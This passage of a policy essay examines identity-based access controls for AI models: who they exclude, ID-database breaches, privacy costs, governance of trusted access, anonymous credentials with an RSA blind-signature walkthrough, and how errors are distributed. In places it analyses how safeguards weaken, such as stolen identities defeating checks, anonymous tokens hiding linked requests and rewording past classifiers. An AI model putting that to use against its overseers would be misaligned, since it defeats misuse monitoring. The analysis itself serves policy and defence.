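Suppose 90% of legitimate users work at established institutions, and 88% of those users hold the credential, compared with only 8% of other legitimate users. The average false-block rate is still 20% (0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.92), but the rule blocks 92% of legitimate users outside those institutions.

### People without accepted papers

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half are children, who can't use Claude anyway because it is only for adults. Nearly all adults have an ID in most regions, but only about 80% do in sub-Saharan Africa. In Niger, the share of men with an ID is 20 percentage points higher than the share of women. Few adults without an ID are likely to apply for advanced help with virology, so these figures matter more for identity checks on every user than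 for trusted access programmes.

Identity checks can exclude people who have ID but not in the required form. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original, physical government document and rules out scans, digital licences and temporary paper IDs. Someone waiting for a replacement licence would need a passport or another card. The rule has a security purpose, since a scan is easier to steal than a card. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, allows several attempts and so far requires the check only in some situations.

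### Independent researchers and small firms

A freelance exploit writer can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access in her own name, however skilled she is. If she registered a firm, she might have to wait a year and find a second certified tester. Anthropic also restricts customers on its Team plan to the lowest access tier, so a small company may have to change plans before it can apply for more access. A one-person business might not be able to meet requirements that a bank would barely notice.

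Freelancers may have a similar problem at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected OpenAI's checks on organisations to tie each developer to a single client. That would make misuse easier to trace, but it wouldn't suit consultants with several clients.

Goldman's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* describes a paper by 23 researchers, academics and creatives who wanted legal and technical protection for independent testing of AI systems, because developers' terms of service often prohibited it. Stanford HAI, a university institute, says outsiders can't confirm companies' safety claims because companies don't release evaluations that others can reproduce. A developer that decides who may test its model has an interest in refusing its harshest critics. Even an honest developer may more readily approve a well-known university than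 an unknown researcher asking an uncomfortable question.

### Scientists abroad and nationals of restricted states

A scientist in a poorer country may be able to prove her identity easily but not her employer's legitimacy. Anthropic prefers evidence from public registries and certification directories for its cyber programme. Such records are presumably scarcer where governments and professional bodies publish less online, but that does not make people there less trustworthy.

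Restrictions on countries can depend on location or nationality, though neither is strong evidence of what a person intends. Anthropic may ban an account created in an unsupported location. The June 2026 directive instead covered foreign nationals wherever they were. A location rule excludes an American aid worker in an unsupported country but admits a foreign student in Boston, while a nationality rule does the opposite.

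Institutional ties are somewhat stronger evidence, but still weak, since most of the research that Anthropic linked to adversarial state institutions was ordinary civilian science. A provider might still accept blocking all such research in biology, where a single dangerous project could do enormous damage and a government could redirect an honest scientist's results.

Excluded users can also go elsewhere. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that restricted access encourages countries to rely on open-weight models and build their own. Her examples include Latam-GPT in Latin America and Singapore's national programme, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A scientist who is refused access can still get answers from an open model she runs privately, but the provider will have no record of that work.

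### The IDScan breach

On 1 September 2026, Brian Krebs revealed that a new dark web service was selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada (Krebs on Security, 2026). He traced the scans to IDScan.net, a verification company in Louisiana. The stolen database also contained more than three million travel documents and international IDs and at least 579,000 medical cards (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*).

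The number of people affected is unclear. IDScan's preliminary estimate was 13 to 15 million (Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). The figure in a later filing was 13 million (Gonzales (2026), in *IDScan Breach Filing*). IDScan hasn't explained how it reached its estimate. Repeat scans could account for part of the gap, because a licence that ten shops scanned could appear in the database ten times.

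IDScan says the intruders had access for about five months. Krebs (2026) explains in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* that they found so much because the company keeps every record by default, and customers on its Basic plan can't change that setting. Craig Keefner, an industry analyst, told Krebs that the whole sector tends to archive scans even when a business needs only a yes or no answer. His group examined 26 vendors and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep ID images.

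IDScan mostly serves businesses such as cannabis shops, gun stores and banks, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic use Persona. A 2025 breach affecting the chat platform Discord is closer to an AI provider's situation because users had submitted the documents online. Hackers breached a customer service contractor's systems and may have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users. According to The Record, the contractor used these photos to review appeals about age decisions. People who contested a wrong decision therefore took an added privacy risk.

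In February, researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on the open internet. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the files revealed 269 possible checks, including comparisons with watchlists and searches for "adverse media" about a person. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the files were interface code that already reaches every user's device, and that clients choose which checks they need. Anthropic's help page doesn't list the checks Anthropic uses. In November, six members of Congress sent questions about data security to firms including Persona.

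When a Claude user verifies their identity, Persona holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view them but doesn't store copies. A breach of Anthropic alone would be less likely to expose the images. Anthropic limits how long Persona can keep them, and a shorter limit would leave fewer to steal.

Breaches also make identity checks less reliable, because attackers get more identities to try. Even if a check stops 95% of false applications, someone with 100 stolen identities has a 99% chance of opening at least one account, assuming the attempts are independent. IDScan's records included infrared and ultraviolet images, which experts warned could help forgers deceive document readers. Those images are less useful against a check that uses an ordinary phone camera, and requiring a live selfie adds another obstacle.

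### A legal name next to every sensitive question

An unverified user may already reveal a lot through their email address, payment card and conversations. Verification connects those conversations to a legal name, a date of birth and a face. The provider can then know that a particular person asked about the symptoms of an infection, then about immigration law, then about viral proteins. A verified security researcher may also reveal unfixed flaws in her employer's software.

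Anthropic says it uses identity data only to confirm who someone is, doesn't train models on it and doesn't share it for marketing. It may still have to disclose the data in response to a valid legal demand. The members of Congress also warned in their letter that foreign adversaries can "infer Americans' behavior through commercial data linked to government credentials", as quoted in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026). A list of verified virologists and penetration testers would presumably also be of interest to intelligence agencies.

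People who expect someone to keep such a record may avoid lawful questions. The direct evidence is anecdotal. In *Identity verification on Claude*, a Hacker News discussion, a commenter from outside the United States wrote that checks through Persona were probably enough to end their use of Claude. That comment doesn't show how many people feel the same way or which questions they would stop asking. Stanford HAI reports that company restrictions and federal legislation had a chilling effect on research into social media, but those barriers to investigators were not identity checks.

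A provider could measure the effect better by introducing the check for a random selection of accounts and comparing how often users of accounts with and without it later ask lawful questions about, say, sexual health or infectious disease. The comparison should include people who abandon their accounts at the check, since they may be the most deterred.

### Who decides whom to trust?

Identity-based access gives a few companies and governments considerable power over who can use the best tools. Hurel accepts some good reasons for access tiers, such as vetting experts before giving them a model with fewer guardrails. She objects that each developer invents its own tiers, and that people who are refused may not know the criteria or be able to challenge the decision.

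Hurel is especially critical of a US executive order from early June 2026. It asked developers to voluntarily show certain models to the government before any other partner, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. By contrast, the EU's AI Act sets out in published law when officials may request information or evaluate a model. Hurel also worries about developers that negotiate alone with a government. Trusted status is commercially valuable, so a company that fears losing it may find it hard to refuse a demand.

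Developers have similar power over their own customers. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its cyber programme "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A testing firm that relies on the programme could lose an important tool if Anthropic misjudges its activity. Long restrictions can also widen the gap between developers, which use their strongest models internally, and the outsiders who might scrutinise them.

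Published criteria would partly address the objection. Anthropic's October rules list the evidence that each type of applicant needs, which makes refusals more predictable and lets outsiders criticise unreasonable requirements. But without figures on rejections, they cannot tell whether Anthropic applies the rules consistently.

Independent vetting could further reduce a developer's power. A university or professional body could vouch for a researcher, so that she doesn't depend on one company's opinion of her work. RUSI has helped develop a matrix, mainly for outside evaluators, that matches levels of access to risks and security controls. Independent bodies can also exclude people, particularly newcomers without connections, but if there were several, an applicant rejected by one could apply to another.

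Time limits would make it harder to leave restrictions in place out of habit, because each one would expire automatically unless someone justified it again. Hurel asks whether the order's thirty-day preview is the shortest period a security review needs or just the one that could be negotiated.

Wider access for defenders reduces the harm from a slow or mistaken decision. An organisation that applies to Anthropic for a higher cyber tier can use a lower tier during the review if it qualifies for that one, though the lowest tier doesn't cover the penetration tests that many firms apply to run.

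Hurel concedes that standards bodies move slowly and proposes agreeing first on minimum disclosure and a shared vocabulary, leaving formal standards for later. That order makes sense because a company can publish its criteria in weeks, while an international standard may take years.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

An *anonymous credential* lets someone prove a fact about herself without revealing who she is. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains a simple relative of it, the single-use token. Suppose a university wants to vouch for the vaccine researcher's biosafety training:

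1. The university, which is the issuer, checks her training in the usual way.
2. Her device picks a random number, k, disguises it and sends it to the university.
3. The university signs the disguised number with a key that it reserves for people with this training.
4. Her device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature, σ, on k. The pair (k, σ) is her token.
5. She sends the token with her question. The provider checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used k before.

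With the widely used RSA signature method, the university has a public key (e, n) and a private key d. Let m be a number that her device computes from k, and r a second random number. Her device sends m × r^e mod n. The university raises this to the power d and returns

(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r mod n,

because raising r to the power e and then d gives r again. Her device divides by r to get σ = m^d, and the provider confirms that σ^e = m. The university never learns m, so it can't recognise the token later, even if it and the provider compare their records.

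To limit repeat use, the university can cap the tokens it issues, for example at 100 per person per hour. More advanced credentials let her device create many tokens, up to a fixed number, after one exchange with the issuer. Her device sends a *zero-knowledge proof* with each token to show that it comes from a valid credential without revealing the credential. Another design keeps a hidden counter in the credential, which the provider updates at each use without learning its value.

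The provider still receives every question, so its classifiers work as before. It knows that the sender has the training, but not her name or which other questions she asked. She has more privacy when more people hold the credential. If a university certifies only three virologists, its signature almost identifies her. Mozilla's *PACT*, a design for the web, would hide which trusted issuer signed. She could still reveal who she is by mentioning her laboratory in the conversation.

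Investigators lose much more. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, a set of slides from the IETF, the internet standards body, says that a provider can't tell whether several tokens came from one person or from different people. Account monitoring needs that information. Without it, every user looks like a newcomer whose requests can't be linked, which is the worst case in the analysis by Sun and colleagues. A quota of five tokens a day would make an attacker take five days to ask 23 questions, but it would slow honest virologists just as much.

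Bans also become harder to enforce. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft standard, says its method supports neither lists of blocked users nor audits of behaviour. A provider can't cancel simple tokens an issuer has already given out. With updatable credentials, it can refuse to return a fresh one after a suspicious request, which ends that credential's use without revealing the user's name. But the attacker may be able to get another credential from the issuer, and the police would have no name to pursue.

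*ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal for anonymous paid access to language models, uses a deposit to discourage abuse. A user who exceeds the agreed limit reveals their secret key and can lose the deposit, but asking a dangerous question within the limit does not reveal the key. Anonymity could also be weaker in practice than in the mathematics. In a reply, omarespejel, a former machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, warned that a provider could link one user's requests by the lengths and timings of the answers.

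At least one AI service can confirm that someone may use it without linking their activity to their identity. Mozilla reports that Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, its cloud system for AI requests, using Privacy Pass, a protocol for unlinkable tokens. This is a simpler task than proving that someone has biosafety training. Anthropic's cyber programme, by contrast, requires a verified name and usually keeps the data. More flexible anonymous credentials are still at an early stage of research. For example, *STAR* (2026) studies anonymous limits for services that include AI tools for personal health questions.

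Anonymous credentials don't by themselves help people whom every issuer refuses. Mozilla warns that if websites trust only a few established issuers, those issuers could become new gatekeepers. Anonymous credentials seem best suited to moderately sensitive subjects, such as health questions or introductory virology, where keeping out casual misuse matters more to a provider than finding a particular person afterwards. For help that could contribute to a pandemic, the ability to connect someone's requests is probably too important to give up.

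### Who bears the errors, and who can contest them

| Error | Who bears it | Do they know? | What can they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks a harmless question | Anyone who asks it, especially people in that field | Yes, if the provider shows the block | Rephrase, or use a weaker model |
| An identity check rejects a genuine document | One applicant, for everything behind the check | Yes, but perhaps not the reason | Try again, or contact support |
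| Age signals wrongly suggest that an adult is a child | One account holder | Yes, Anthropic sends an email | Pass an age check |
| A cyber programme rejects a qualified applicant | The applicant and any colleagues who need access | Yes | Reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence |
| A rule excludes a country or a type of applicant | Everyone in the category | Only if the rule is public | Usually nothing, unless they can leave the category |

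Errors by identity-based safeguards fall on the same people each time. A researcher in an unsupported country loses harmless answers along with sensitive ones, and rewording her questions doesn't help. Errors by content classifiers are usually smaller and spread over more people. A student whose question triggers a classifier loses one answer and can ask again in different words.

The difference is smaller for specialists. A virologist on the public version of Fable loses the stronger model's help with most of her professional questions, and rewording them won't reliably restore it. An identity check could be her only way to get those answers, so for her the content rule may be the greater burden.

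Appeals work best when the provider has made a factual mistake. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that an adult can have a disabled account reinstated by passing a check with Yoti, an age verification firm. People with banned accounts can fill in an appeal form after logging in. But when a country rule excludes someone, there is no mistake to correct, because the provider is right about where she lives. She would have to challenge the rule itself, and these appeals are for reviewing individual accounts.

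Providers are also less likely to notice when they wrongly exclude people than when they wrongly block questions. Staff can review the record of a blocked question, but they have no record of a scientist who reads the entry requirements and decides not to apply. A count of rejected applications will therefore always understate how many people the rule keeps out.
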